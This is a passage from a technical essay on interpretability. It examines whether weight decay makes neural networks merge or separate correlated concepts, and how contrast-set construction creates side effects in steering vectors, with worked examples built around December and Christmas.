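If words occurred independently, interference would only be noise that the network has to filter out with a negative bias and the ReLU. When words are correlated, interference also carries information. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a positive dot product between their vectors moves the reconstructed value for "Christmas" in the right direction more often than not. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

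Suppose the Christmas direction has a squared length of 0.6 and a bias of −0.4, so the network reconstructs Christmas as 0.2 when it appears alone. If December and "Day" are also present, and each has a dot product of 0.2 with Christmas, the reconstructed value rises to 0.6, which is closer to the correct value of 1. In a passage with December and "Day" but no Christmas, the bias cancels the 0.4 they contribute, so the output is correctly zero.

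The trained network behaved much like this. It rebuilt "Christmas" as only 0.2 when no other word was present. Context improved the result in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas", 81% of those that contained "Beatles", and all of those that contained "mbar", a unit of air pressure. The network could hardly rebuild "Beatles" or the band members' surnames in isolation, but in context its reconstructions explained more than half of the variance of each. A passage that mentions all twelve months doesn't produce a false "Christmas", because the months' contributions nearly cancel.

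This is an attractive explanation of steering side effects. In the worked example, adding $a$ times the December direction raises the input to the Christmas ReLU by $0.2a$. The rebuilt Christmas value rises at once if Christmas is already in the passage, but if the passage is empty, it does not change until $a$ exceeds 2. So the same steering vector could have a side effect on one text and none on another. Prieto and colleagues did not steer their networks, so this remains a prediction.

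### What sharing saves in weights

Constructive interference also allows smaller weights. A network that filters out interference needs a squared length of about 1 for each word it represents. The squared entries of $W$ then add up to roughly the number of words, or 10,000 if it represents them all. Suppose the network instead projects its input onto the $m$ directions along which the data vary most. The product $W^\top W$ is then a projection matrix, with $m$ singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so

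$$\|W\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) = m$$

With a width of 200, the projection's squared weights sum to 200 instead of 10,000. Because the encoder and decoder share one matrix, this sum equals the nuclear norm of $W^\top W$, so weight decay favours the projection for the same reason it favoured low rank in the linear network.

For example, suppose a network stores the twelve months as directions spaced evenly around a circle. Each direction has a squared length of 1/6, so the total is 2 instead of 12. Neighbouring months have a cosine similarity of 0.87. If the strengths of the months rose and fell over the year like a cosine, the network would rebuild them perfectly, with one sixth of each value coming from the month itself and five sixths from the others.

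Real passages don't follow a cosine, and the projection loses everything that varies outside the plane. A passage that mentions only December is reconstructed as a mixture of several winter months. The solution with smaller weights is therefore accurate only if most of the variation in the data lies along a few directions. Prieto and colleagues found that longer passages needed fewer directions to explain 95% of their variance, and that a linear probe could then reproduce more of the network's output. The norm argument shows that weight decay favours sharing, but comparing 10,000 with 200 doesn't show how much accuracy a network will lose in exchange for smaller weights. Prieto and colleagues have no complete theory of when training produces each solution.

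### Width changes which concepts share

In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues varied only the width. They generated artificial data with 12 concepts arranged in a circle, like months, so that neighbours often occurred together and opposites rarely did. They then trained a linear autoencoder and a ReLU autoencoder at widths from 2 to 12.

The linear network always kept the directions of greatest variance. Below a width of 6, the ReLU network did nearly the same and arranged the concepts in a circle. From 6 to 10, it stored the concepts in pairs, with each pair at opposite ends of its own line. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs. As the width approached 12, each concept got its own direction.

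On the circle, concepts that occur together have similar directions, as the merging view predicts. In the paired arrangement that appears at width 6, the concepts that share a line are ones that rarely occur together, as June and December would be, and the ReLU removes the negative interference between them. A moderately narrow layer therefore still forces concepts to share dimensions, but not necessarily with their correlates. Only the narrowest layers in this experiment produced the overlap that the merging view predicts.

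*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between incidental and structural interference. Interference is incidental when a network reuses dimensions for concepts that almost never appear together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. It is structural when concepts share dimensions because of a real relationship between them, such as the cyclic order of the days of the week. Steering towards December should also affect Christmas or January if the interference is structural, but could affect a concept unrelated to winter if it is incidental.

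Ivanov and colleagues study such arrangements through the matrix $WW^\top$, which doesn't depend on the order in which the concepts are listed. In their example, a network stores rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as opposite ends of a separate line. The matrix has eigenvalue 1.5 on the plane and 2 on the line, and concepts in different eigenspaces don't interfere. This identifies the groups that share dimensions, but geometry alone doesn't always show why they share them. Marine biology and abstract algebra at opposite ends of a line would also produce an eigenvalue of 2, so one has to check the data as well. Ivanov and colleagues cite steering side effects as a consequence of interference, but only as motivation, and they don't test the link.

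### Clusters in real text

For the Wikipedia data, Prieto and colleagues plotted the word directions with UMAP, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a flat surface and keeps near neighbours together where possible. At a width of 200, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. At 800 the clusters were weaker, but clear clusters returned with weight decay. Clusters also appeared with two other mapping methods and in networks trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

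This is the most direct evidence that weight decay and narrow layers have similar effects, but it is mostly visual. UMAP can show a cluster even when words in a group are only slightly closer to one another than to the rest, and the maps don't show whether a typical overlap is 0.1 or 0.9. In the extended comparison, clusters persisted over a wider range of widths with weight decay than without it. But the researchers set weight decay to 4, forty times the 0.1 common in language-model pretraining, so we can infer little about the effect of 0.1.

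Concepts can overlap in this way without merging. Prieto and colleagues say that a concept is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with another's and a linear decoder can still recover it to a chosen accuracy. If only a nonlinear decoder can recover it, the concept is in nonlinear superposition. The months are in linear superposition, since a linear decoder recovers them with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

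At a width of 800 and an accuracy threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. The other 5,405 were in neither group, presumably because the network didn't reconstruct them accurately enough. A frequent word can also pass the linear test if it barely shares its direction with other words, so the 522 isn't a count of words that benefit from their correlates. Constructive interference may also help many of the 4,073 words that needed the ReLU, as it does "Beatles", but a linear projection alone doesn't describe how the network stores most words at this width.

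The best evidence for merging itself comes from words the network reconstructed poorly. Even those with an $R^2$ below 0.3 clustered by meaning. At a width of 200, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate regions within a larger science cluster, though the network had captured little about many of the individual words. Prieto and colleagues explain that the network projects such a word onto directions the word shares with its correlates but fails to capture most of what is specific to the word. A rare astronomical term, for example, may be represented as little more than "astronomy". The same thing happened in the two-concept example when the network lost the difference mode.

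Whether a word is merged with its correlates seems to depend on its frequency. As the width grew, the months became nearly orthogonal to one another while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still kept their ordered arrangement. A bottleneck can therefore separate one group of correlates and leave another merged, so a single figure for how much a network merges concepts would hide this variation.

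How far these results apply to language models depends partly on the weights shared by the encoder and decoder, because separate readouts can reduce cross-talk even when concept directions overlap. Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated concepts of equal variance, with directions spread as evenly as possible, a linear decoder that reuses the encoder has $n/m$ times the error of the best separate decoder, where $n$ is the number of concepts and $m$ the number of dimensions. For 10,000 concepts in 800 dimensions, that is 12.5 times the error. But in the linear autoencoder of Kunin and colleagues, weight decay makes the decoder match the encoder even without tied weights. So I expect tied weights to matter less in strongly regularized networks that reconstruct their input than in networks that use their activations for something else.

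The concepts are also simple, since each is the presence of one word. People usually steer language models towards qualities such as a sentiment, a style or a willingness to refuse, which no single word determines. Prieto and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, with 768 dimensions and a weight decay of 0.05, and found both semantic clusters and the months arranged in a circle. But its task was to list every word that had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task, and they had no version without weight decay to compare it with.

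### Next-token prediction as a nuclear-norm problem

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory for the task that language models perform. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is the dot product of a vector for that token and a vector for the context. If the rows of $A$ are the token vectors and the columns of $B$ are the context vectors, then $Z = AB$ contains all the logits.

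Zhao and colleagues assume that the network is flexible enough to produce any context vectors. Training with a squared penalty on $A$ and $B$ then becomes a nuclear-norm problem for $Z$, by the same identity as before. The rank of $Z$ cannot exceed the model's width.

They then let the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty shrink towards zero. Most tokens never follow a given context in the training data, so a perfect model would give them zero probability, which requires an infinite gap in the logits. Tokens that do follow the context need only finite gaps that match their frequencies. The solution therefore splits into two parts:

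$$Z_\lambda \approx Z_{\text{freq}} + R(\lambda)\, Z_{\text{set}}, \qquad R(\lambda) \to \infty \ \text{ as } \ \lambda \to 0$$

The first part encodes how often each token follows each context, while the second depends only on which tokens ever follow it. For each context, $Z_{\text{set}}$ gives equal scores to all tokens that occur and scores at least 1 lower to all tokens that don't. It has the smallest nuclear norm of all matrices that meet these conditions.

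As $R(\lambda)$ grows, the second part dominates. Two contexts that allow the same set of next tokens get vectors that point in the same direction, even if those tokens' frequencies differ. Zhao and colleagues call this subspace collapse. In a small transformer trained on children's stories, "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" had closely aligned vectors, because similar words can follow both.

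A cosine near 1 is weaker support for merging here than it looks, because two context vectors can point in almost the same direction without the contexts having merged. Suppose "In December we went" and "At Christmas we went" can each continue only with "skiing" or "home", and that skiing has a probability of 90% after the December context and 30% after the Christmas one. As the penalty vanishes, the directions of the two context vectors converge, because the part they share grows without limit while the part that distinguishes them keeps a fixed size. A readout made from the skiing vector minus the home vector still gives the log odds of skiing, which are 2.2 for the December context and −0.85 for the Christmas one.

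Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, look for concepts in this structure. They build a table that records whether each word ever follows each context, subtract each column's average and compute the singular value decomposition. This table approximates $Z_{\text{set}}$ well. In a small dataset of sentences about living things, the leading direction separated animals from plants, and the next separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer trained on such sentences learned broad categories like "animals" by the 20th pass through the data, and finer ones like "lives in water" only between the 40th and 200th.

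Low-rank pressure keeps or removes these singular directions, which often have no clear meaning on their own. Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine the signs of five to seven of them to find readable groups such as months or past-tense verbs. So if regularization removes the weakest directions, it may blur distinctions within many groups at once rather than remove a particular concept.

### When the vocabulary is larger than the width

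The nuclear-norm problem is valid at any width, but the results about its solution assume that the width is at least the size of the vocabulary. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, a model with 128 dimensions had 104 tokens and one with 256 dimensions had 128. Real language models have fewer dimensions than tokens. GPT-2-XL, for example, has 1,600 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. The theory therefore isolates the effect of penalizing weights in a model without a bottleneck at its output, and it doesn't cover models with one, where merging should be strongest.

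Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a narrower model, of width $m$, keeps the $m$ directions with the largest singular values. A test on synthetic data supported this, though it used squared error instead of the usual prediction loss. If they are right, words that differ only along the discarded directions would receive the same vector and so be fully merged.

Other assumptions also make the theory a weak guide to weight decay. The theory assumes a penalty on the context vectors, whereas weight decay penalizes the weights that compute them. It also describes models that fit their training data about as well as possible, which large language models don't. And its vanishing penalty approximates very long training without any penalty, so the limiting result doesn't imply that more weight decay means more overlap. The nuclear-norm problem at a fixed $\lambda$ does suggest that a stronger penalty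 increases overlap, because it removes more of the weak directions, but Zhao and colleagues don't analyze that case.

Word embeddings, which represent each word by one fixed vector, provide better evidence about width. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings from a table of how often words in a 25,000-word vocabulary occur together in Wikipedia. They deleted every entry that linked one month to another. With 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their dot products closely matched the deleted entries.

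At full width, the dot products copy the table, so the deletion would have left the months with no association. The narrow width restored the association because words like "ski" occur more often with winter months and words like "beach" with summer ones. Adding a few of these seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not. A bottleneck can therefore make two concepts overlap because they share correlates, even when the data doesn't directly show them occurring together. If this happens in language models, steering might affect concepts that we couldn't identify by counting co-occurrences.

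The same theory also weakens the case for regularization as the main cause. With the co-occurrence table intact, the months form a circle even at full width, where there is no bottleneck. Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder instead gave each concept its own direction once it was wide enough. The results differ because an autoencoder has to rebuild each word exactly, so it benefits from keeping correlates apart when it can, whereas a word embedding has to reproduce the co-occurrences, which requires overlap. Next-token prediction partly resembles both tasks, since "December" and "Christmas" make similar words likely but still call for different predictions.

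### Circles and maps that computation produces

Networks can also form orderly arrangements when their inputs have no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. They trained another to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no number or city tended to appear with any other. The first network nevertheless arranged the numbers in circles, and a linear probe on the second recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the probe's training data with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

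Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features. They represent a quantity required for the network's calculation, such as a longitude or a cosine, whereas presence-coding features represent whether something is there. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the city network's coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. The network's accuracy therefore depends mostly on these directions, and the map exists because the task requires it.

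A circle or map inside a language model is therefore not enough to show constructive interference. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement matches which concepts occur together in the data. That check can fail to separate the explanations in real text, because nearby places are also mentioned together more often. Karkada and colleagues found that maps can also be read from word embeddings trained only on co-occurrence. They explain the maps and the circle of months by a symmetry in the data, in which the association between two words depends only on the distance in space or time between the things they name. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

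Steering would have different effects under the two explanations. If December is a presence-coding feature, adding more of its direction strengthens December and may also strengthen Christmas. If the network stores the time of year as a cosine, adding more of the cosine direction changes the time of year represented. A moderate push might turn October into December, and a larger one could produce a value that matches no month.

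## The case that weight decay keeps concepts apart

Merging concepts lets a network use smaller weights only because correlated concepts partly predict one another. If concepts occur independently, merging doesn't help, so a network under strong weight decay shrinks its weights by dropping some concepts entirely, and the ones it keeps barely overlap. This is the best starting point for the view that weight decay keeps concepts apart.

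### Fewer concepts, less overlap

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control how many concepts a small network stores. They trained the ReLU autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with 10 to 100 hidden dimensions, on artificial data containing 1,000 independent concepts. Each example contained one concept on average. Some concepts were more common than others, and in most runs a concept's frequency fell as a power of its rank.

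To count the stored concepts, they measured the length of each concept direction $w_i$ and took the fraction longer than one half:

$$\phi_{1/2} = \frac{\text{number of concepts with } \|w_i\| > 1/2}{n}$$

The exact cutoff hardly matters, because nearly all the lengths were close to either 0 or 1.

The decay strength $\gamma$ ran from −1 to 1, and its sign needs care. Positive values are ordinary weight decay. For negative values, the update is

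$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\,|\gamma|\; w_i\left(\frac{1}{\|w_i\|} - 1\right)$$

which lengthens directions shorter than 1 and shortens longer ones. "Weak" decay in these experiments therefore often means an active push to store every concept. The ten evenly spaced values in the main experiments also skip zero, so they don't show what happens when one simply turns decay off.

With strong positive decay, the fraction of concepts stored ($\phi_{1/2}$) was about $m/n$, the ratio of dimensions to concepts, so a network with 100 dimensions stored about 100 of its 1,000 concepts. With negative decay, it stored nearly all of them on overlapping directions. In larger networks with 10,240 concepts, a decay of 0.1 was enough to bring the fraction close to $m/n$.

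The network drops the rarest concepts first, which limits how much of the data it loses. If frequency is proportional to $1/i$ for the concept of rank $i$, the 100 most common of 1,000 concepts account for 69% of all occurrences, so dropping the other 900 loses only 31%. The networks came closest to storing exactly the top $m$ concepts at a decay of about 0.5. Stronger decay also removed concepts that would have fitted without any overlap.

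Steering one of the remaining concepts leaves the others alone, because their directions are nearly orthogonal and the network reads along the same directions it writes. But nobody can steer towards a concept the network has dropped. Liu and colleagues also found that networks with more superposition had lower loss at the same width, and they recommend encouraging superposition.

Language models don't seem to drop concepts in this way. In the output layers of four model families, every token had a vector of substantial length, even though there were far more tokens than dimensions and nothing pushed the vectors towards unit length. Liu and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss may be the reason, since giving even an unimportant token a vector that points away from the others can lower that loss.

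### How overlap falls with width

Storing every concept needn't mean much overlap if the network is wide. The Welch bound, given earlier for the largest overlap, limits the average overlap too. To see why, take $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions and add up the squares of all their dot products, including each direction's product with itself. This total can't be smaller than $n^2/m$. The $n$ self-products contribute $n$, and dividing the rest among the $n(n-1)$ other products gives

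$$\text{average squared overlap} \;\ge\; \frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} \approx \frac1m \quad \text{for } n \gg m$$

Typical overlap is therefore about $1/\sqrt m$, or 0.1 at a width of 100 and 0.05 at a width of 400. Random directions overlap by about the same amount, because the squared cosines between one direction and $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a random direction has an average squared cosine of $1/m$ with any of them.

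In the networks with negative decay, the most common concepts came close to this limit. Roughly $m^2/2$ concepts could do so, or about 5,000 at a width of 100. Rarer concepts overlapped more, and in some networks their average squared overlap was near 1 and barely shrank as the width grew. These concepts had practically merged, although they were independent of one another. A supporter of separation could fairly point out that strong decay would have removed these concepts.

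A September 2026 paper by the same group helps with the missing case of no decay. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained this kind of network on a loss that contains only the reconstruction error. With 10,000 equally common concepts, narrow networks split them into a group with directions of substantial length and a group with almost none. Wide networks stored them all. The critical width between the two regimes grows as

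$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

where $E$ is the average number of concepts present at once. For $E = 50$ and $n = 10{,}000$ this is about 265, up to a constant factor.

The transition depends on which of two errors is larger. Dropping a concept adds the same error at any width, while storing it adds interference, which grows with the number of concepts present and shrinks as the network gets wider. When some concepts are more common than others, the network stores the rarest last and gives the most common ones more room.

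A narrow layer can therefore drop independent concepts even without weight decay. But at every width Guo and colleagues tested, the network still had superposition, storing more concepts than it had dimensions. Strong weight decay in the earlier experiments also removed the overlap.

How much this matters for steering depends on how large the overlaps are. At GPT-2-XL's width of 1,600, the typical overlap between independent concepts would be about 0.025, so steering along one concept's direction would barely change the reading of any particular unrelated concept. Removing that overlap would be a modest benefit compared with preventing an overlap of 0.6 between December and Christmas.

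### One mixed neuron or two separate ones

Networks can also store correlated concepts separately, at least when training penalizes activity as well as weights. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) studied the conditions under which each neuron responds to only one concept, which they call a modular code. Modular codes have orthogonal concept directions, but a code with orthogonal directions isn't necessarily modular, because rotating the activation space preserves all angles and can still make every neuron respond to several concepts.

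Their network is a linear autoencoder that must rebuild its input exactly, with activities $z$ that are never negative. Among all such networks, they look for the one with the smallest

$$\langle \|z\|^2 \rangle + \lambda\left(\|W_{\text{in}}\|_F^2 + \|W_{\text{out}}\|_F^2\right)$$

The average squared activity term penalizes energy use, and the other term is the weight penalty. For concept directions of fixed length, the weight penalty is smallest when the directions are orthogonal, regardless of the data, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

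The energy penalty depends on the data. Suppose December and Christmas each appear in half of all texts, with a correlation of 0.8. Then 45% of texts mention both, 45% mention neither, 5% mention only December and 5% only Christmas. Let $d$ and $c$ be 1 when their concept is present and 0 otherwise. Two separate neurons with activities $d$ and $c$ are each active half the time, so their combined energy is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

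A mixed neuron could add the concepts. Its activity $d + c$ is 2 in 45% of texts and 1 in 10%, so its energy is $0.45 \times 4 + 0.1 = 1.9$. It could instead take the difference $d - c$, but that is −1 for a text that mentions only Christmas, so the neuron needs a bias of 1 to avoid going negative. This bias makes it active in nearly every text, and its energy is $0.9 + 0.05 \times 4 = 1.1$. Both mixed neurons use more energy than the separate pair. The difference neuron still uses more at a correlation of 0.99, where its energy is 1.005.

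If we remove the texts that mention only Christmas and make the other three kinds equally common, the correlation falls to 0.5, but the difference neuron no longer needs a bias. It is active only for texts that mention December without Christmas, so its energy is 1/3. The separate neurons with the lowest energy are one for Christmas and one for the absence of December, which use 1/3 each and 2/3 together. The network still needs other neurons to rebuild both concepts exactly, but mixing the concepts in the difference neuron now takes less energy than using two separate ones, even though the concepts are less correlated.

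The important difference is whether every combination of extreme values occurs, which Dorrell and colleagues describe in terms of the concepts' joint range. For concepts $s_j$ shifted to have mean zero, and with signs chosen so that each one's minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum, they proved that the best code is modular if and only if

$$\Big(\min_i\, w \cdot s^{(i)}\Big)^2 + \sum_{j \ne k} w_j w_k \langle s_j s_k \rangle \;>\; \sum_j \Big(w_j \min_i s_j^{(i)}\Big)^2$$

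for every set of nonzero mixing weights $w$, where $i$ runs over the examples. The leftmost term is the squared bias of a mixed neuron, and the right side adds up the squared biases of the separate neurons that would replace it. Correlation does appear in the middle. But if all extreme combinations occur, the inequality holds however strong the correlations are.

The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one task, a ReLU network was given an image with a single lit pixel and trained to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and where in that region it was. With penalties on activity and weights, separate neurons encoded the region and the position within it. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data made many neurons encode both. Adding correlations of similar statistical strength while keeping every combination had a smaller effect.

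This is weaker support for weight decay than it first seems, because the condition doesn't include the strength $\lambda$ of the weight penalty. Decay favours orthogonal directions, but the energy cost and the ban on negative activity determine whether mixing is worthwhile. The ReLU network in the pixel task didn't separate the two questions without these constraints. Ordinary language-model training has no explicit energy cost, and the activation vectors that researchers usually steer can have negative entries.

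Exact reconstruction is another strong assumption. Dorrell and colleagues tested a dataset with four combinations of two concepts, one of which occurred in only 1% of examples. With a heavy penalty on errors, the network reconstructed all four and stayed modular, but when they reduced the penalty, it failed to reconstruct the rare combination and mixed the concepts. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, texts that mention only Christmas make up 0.25% of the data. If the penalty is low enough, a network could fail to reconstruct these texts too, and strong correlation would then cause mixing after all.

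Concepts can also look entangled when a correlated variable goes unmeasured. Dorrell and colleagues simulated a network that tracked three objects with correlated positions, using separate neurons for each. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would find neurons that seemed to respond to both but actually tracked the third. An apparent mixture of two concepts in a language model could likewise be a representation of a single correlated concept that nobody measured.

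### Neural collapse

The most orderly separation occurs in image classifiers. When training continues long after a classifier fits its training images, its last layer often develops a regular geometry called neural collapse. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its properties. All images in a class produce almost the same activations. The class means, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Each class's readout direction lines up with its mean.

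The angle follows from the symmetry. If $K$ vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine $c$, the squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c = 0$, so

$$c = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The directions for three classes point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart, and the directions for ten classes have pairwise cosines of −0.11. In either case, no arrangement can keep every pair farther apart.

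Weight decay favours class vectors that point as far away from each other as possible, because this gives the most separation for a given length. Two class vectors of equal length that are a distance of 2 apart each have length 1 if they point in opposite directions, but length 1.41 if they are perpendicular. The sum of their squared lengths, which weight decay penalises, is therefore 2 when they are opposite and 4 when they are perpendicular.

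The readout vectors can line up with centred class means only if they add up to zero. The gradient of the usual classification loss never changes their sum, because raising every class's score by the same amount leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. With plain gradient descent, only weight decay acts on the sum, shrinking it by the same fraction at every step until it is almost zero.

Across about 3,900 training runs on three image datasets, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues found that stronger decay brought networks closer to collapse. Without decay, no network collapsed within a realistic training time. The effect also depended on how the optimizer applied the decay. On images of clothing, the misalignment between readouts and class means fell by about 80% from its starting value with Adam, which passes the penalty through the gradient, but by only 45% with AdamW, the usual choice for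 language models.

Part of the collapse still occurs with AdamW. In a comparison of the best-aligned runs for four optimizers, AdamW's class means came closest to equal separation, but its readouts were the worst aligned. Steering depends on the readouts as well as the concept directions, so even when class means are evenly spaced, pushing along one of them may not change the class scores as intended.

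Collapse is much weaker evidence that a network separates concepts that are not labels. For example, a classifier of dog breeds may be trained on photos in which huskies often appear on snow. When the network has collapsed, a husky on snow and a husky on grass have the same activations, so a probe for snow can learn only which breeds tend to appear with it. The network has separated huskies from poodles but completely merged snow with husky. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) defines a collapsed layer as one that contains information only about the target.

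Networks that predict numbers instead of classes can have correlated targets. In one dataset, the targets are four measurements of how long the same matrix multiplication takes on a graphics chip. The four times are nearly interchangeable, and in the collapsed layers the network's activations varied along essentially one direction, which the four targets shared. In networks that predicted speed and steering angle in a driving simulator, the layers collapsed with a weight decay of 0.005 but not with 0.0005 or less, although the networks with less decay also had low error.

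These results suggest a different reading of the equal angles in classifiers, which is that classes end up far apart because they never occur together. Each image has only one label, so with $K$ equally common classes, the correlation between any two labels is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, which is also the cosine between their class means. Rangamani and Unal describe both kinds of collapse as the activations taking on the covariance of the targets. If a network had to predict December and Christmas as separate labels for the same text, the same tendency would give them a positive overlap.

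### Why the toy models disagree

Liu and colleagues' networks drop concepts under strong decay, while Prieto and colleagues' networks group them with their correlates. Both results can come from the same reduction in squared weights. A network that stores $m$ independent concepts on perpendicular directions of length 1 has squared weights that add up to $m$, as does the low-rank projection that Prieto and colleagues describe. Both solutions use $m$ directions and discard the rest. They differ only in whether those directions stand for single concepts or groups of correlated ones.

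In a linear network, the strongest directions are those along which the data varies most. If the concepts are independent and some vary more than others, each direction represents a single concept, so cutting the weakest direction removes one concept. When concepts are correlated, the weakest direction is a blend, such as the difference between December and Christmas, and cutting it merges them.

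In the two-concept autoencoder solved earlier, a single penalty, $L = 0.2$, can produce both outcomes. It removes any mode of strength 0.2 or less. The table shows its effect on three pairs of concepts.

| Variances of the two concepts | Correlation | Strengths of the modes | What happens at $L = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.2 | 0 | 1 and 0.2 | The network drops the weaker concept |
| 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 and 0.2 | The concepts merge |
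| 1 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.06 and 0.14 | The weaker concept becomes a short vector along the stronger one |

The pair in the last row is probably the most typical of real text, where one concept is usually more common than the other. After the weak mode disappears, the common concept's direction has length 0.87 and the rare one's has length 0.23, and the cosine between them is 1. The network has dropped the rare concept by Liu and colleagues' measure, because its length is below one half, but has merged the two concepts by the cosine. Two researchers using these different measures could therefore both correctly report opposite effects of weight decay.

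With a ReLU, a network can store more independent concepts than it has dimensions, but constructive interference still makes correlated concepts easier to store.

Supporters of separation can still claim that weight decay removes overlap between unrelated concepts that share dimensions only because the network has too few. They can also claim that when a network has to read both concepts exactly, the weights are smallest if the concepts' directions are orthogonal. But they can't claim that strong decay keeps a rare concept from merging with a common correlate. The case that decay merges concepts is stronger there, but not for concepts with no statistical connection.

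If both are right within these limits, raising the weight decay in a single network should reduce the overlap between unrelated concepts and increase it between correlated ones. Almost all pairs of concepts in a large vocabulary are close to unrelated, so the average overlap across all pairs could fall even while the overlap between December and Christmas rose.

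## The case that data and vector construction matter more

Researchers estimate a steering vector from two sets of texts. If those sets differ in other ways besides the target concept, the vector will include those differences too. On this view, most side effects of steering come from the texts and the estimation method, and would appear even in a network that stored every concept in its own perpendicular direction.

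### How a contrast set contaminates a vector

Suppose a network stores December along $w_1$ and Christmas along $w_2$, which are perpendicular and have length 1. The activations for a text are

$$h = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + g$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 if the text mentions the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and $g$ is everything else. To build a December vector, a researcher collects positive texts, which all mention December, and negative texts, which never do. Christmas appears in 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones. If $g$ has the same average in both sets, the difference of means is

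$$v = w_1 + (0.9 - 0.1)\,w_2 = w_1 + 0.8\,w_2$$

Steering along $v$ with strength $a$ raises the Christmas reading by $0.8a$, although nothing is entangled in storage.

Sampling texts at random produces these percentages, 90% and 10%, if each concept appears in half of all texts and their correlation is 0.8, as in the earlier examples. A researcher who builds a vector from the kind of text the network was trained on therefore copies that text's correlations into the vector.

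A balanced contrast set removes the extra term. If Christmas appears equally often in both sets, whether in half the texts or in none, the coefficient of $w_2$ is zero and $v = w_1$. But the researcher has to know that Christmas is a correlate and find texts that mention December without it. At a correlation of 0.8, these make up 5% of all texts, so collecting 250 of them means searching about 5,000 texts, or about 100,000 at a correlation of 0.99.

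Contamination also makes separately stored concepts look entangled. By symmetry, a Christmas vector built from random texts is $w_2 + 0.8\,w_1$. Its cosine with the December vector is 0.98, even though the stored directions are orthogonal. A high cosine between two estimated vectors is therefore weak evidence that the network stores the concepts on shared directions.

Now suppose the stored directions do overlap, by 0.3. That is about the overlap that a penalty of $L = 0.1$ produced in the two-concept autoencoder. If the next layer reads each concept along its own direction, one unit of steering along the unbalanced vector changes the readings by

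$$\text{December: } 1 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 1.24 \qquad \text{Christmas: } 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1$$

Christmas rises by 0.89 for every unit that December rises. The contrast set alone would have given 0.8 and the overlap alone 0.3, so the combined effect is less than their sum. For an overlap $c$ and a difference in rates $\delta$, the side effect per unit of target is $(c + \delta)/(1 + c\delta)$.

The table gives this ratio for several overlaps. The last column gives the effect that a repaired vector of length 1, which leaves the Christmas reading unchanged, still has on December.

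| Stored overlap | Side effect, unbalanced texts (90% and 10%) | Side effect, balanced texts | Strength on December after full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 (merged) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

When a steering vector is built from unbalanced texts, its side effect is between 0.8 and 1 regardless of the overlap, so a researcher can infer almost nothing about storage from it. The side effect equals the overlap if the texts are balanced. Rebuilding a vector from balanced texts is therefore a useful test of where a side effect comes from.

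These figures assume that the network reads along the concept directions. If its Christmas readout is unaffected by December, stored overlap no longer matters, and the side effect is 0.8 times the steering strength with the unbalanced texts and zero with the balanced ones.

### What predicts whether steering works

If the texts used to build a vector matter most, how well steering works should depend more on the dataset than on the model. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) compared 40 datasets in two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion. Most of the datasets consist of multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which displays a given behaviour. They measured steerability as the slope of a line relating steering strength to the model's average preference for the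 answer that displays the behaviour.

The same behaviours tended to be steerable across the models. The rank correlation in steerability between models was 0.77, and 0.59 when the test prompts had added instructions pushing the model towards or away from the behaviour. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

The correlation supports a weaker conclusion. It compares rankings, so it would be the same even if one model's regularization had made every behaviour harder to steer. Two models that learn from similar text may also store a behaviour in similar ways, in which case what looks like an effect of the dataset is partly an effect of how both models store the behaviour.

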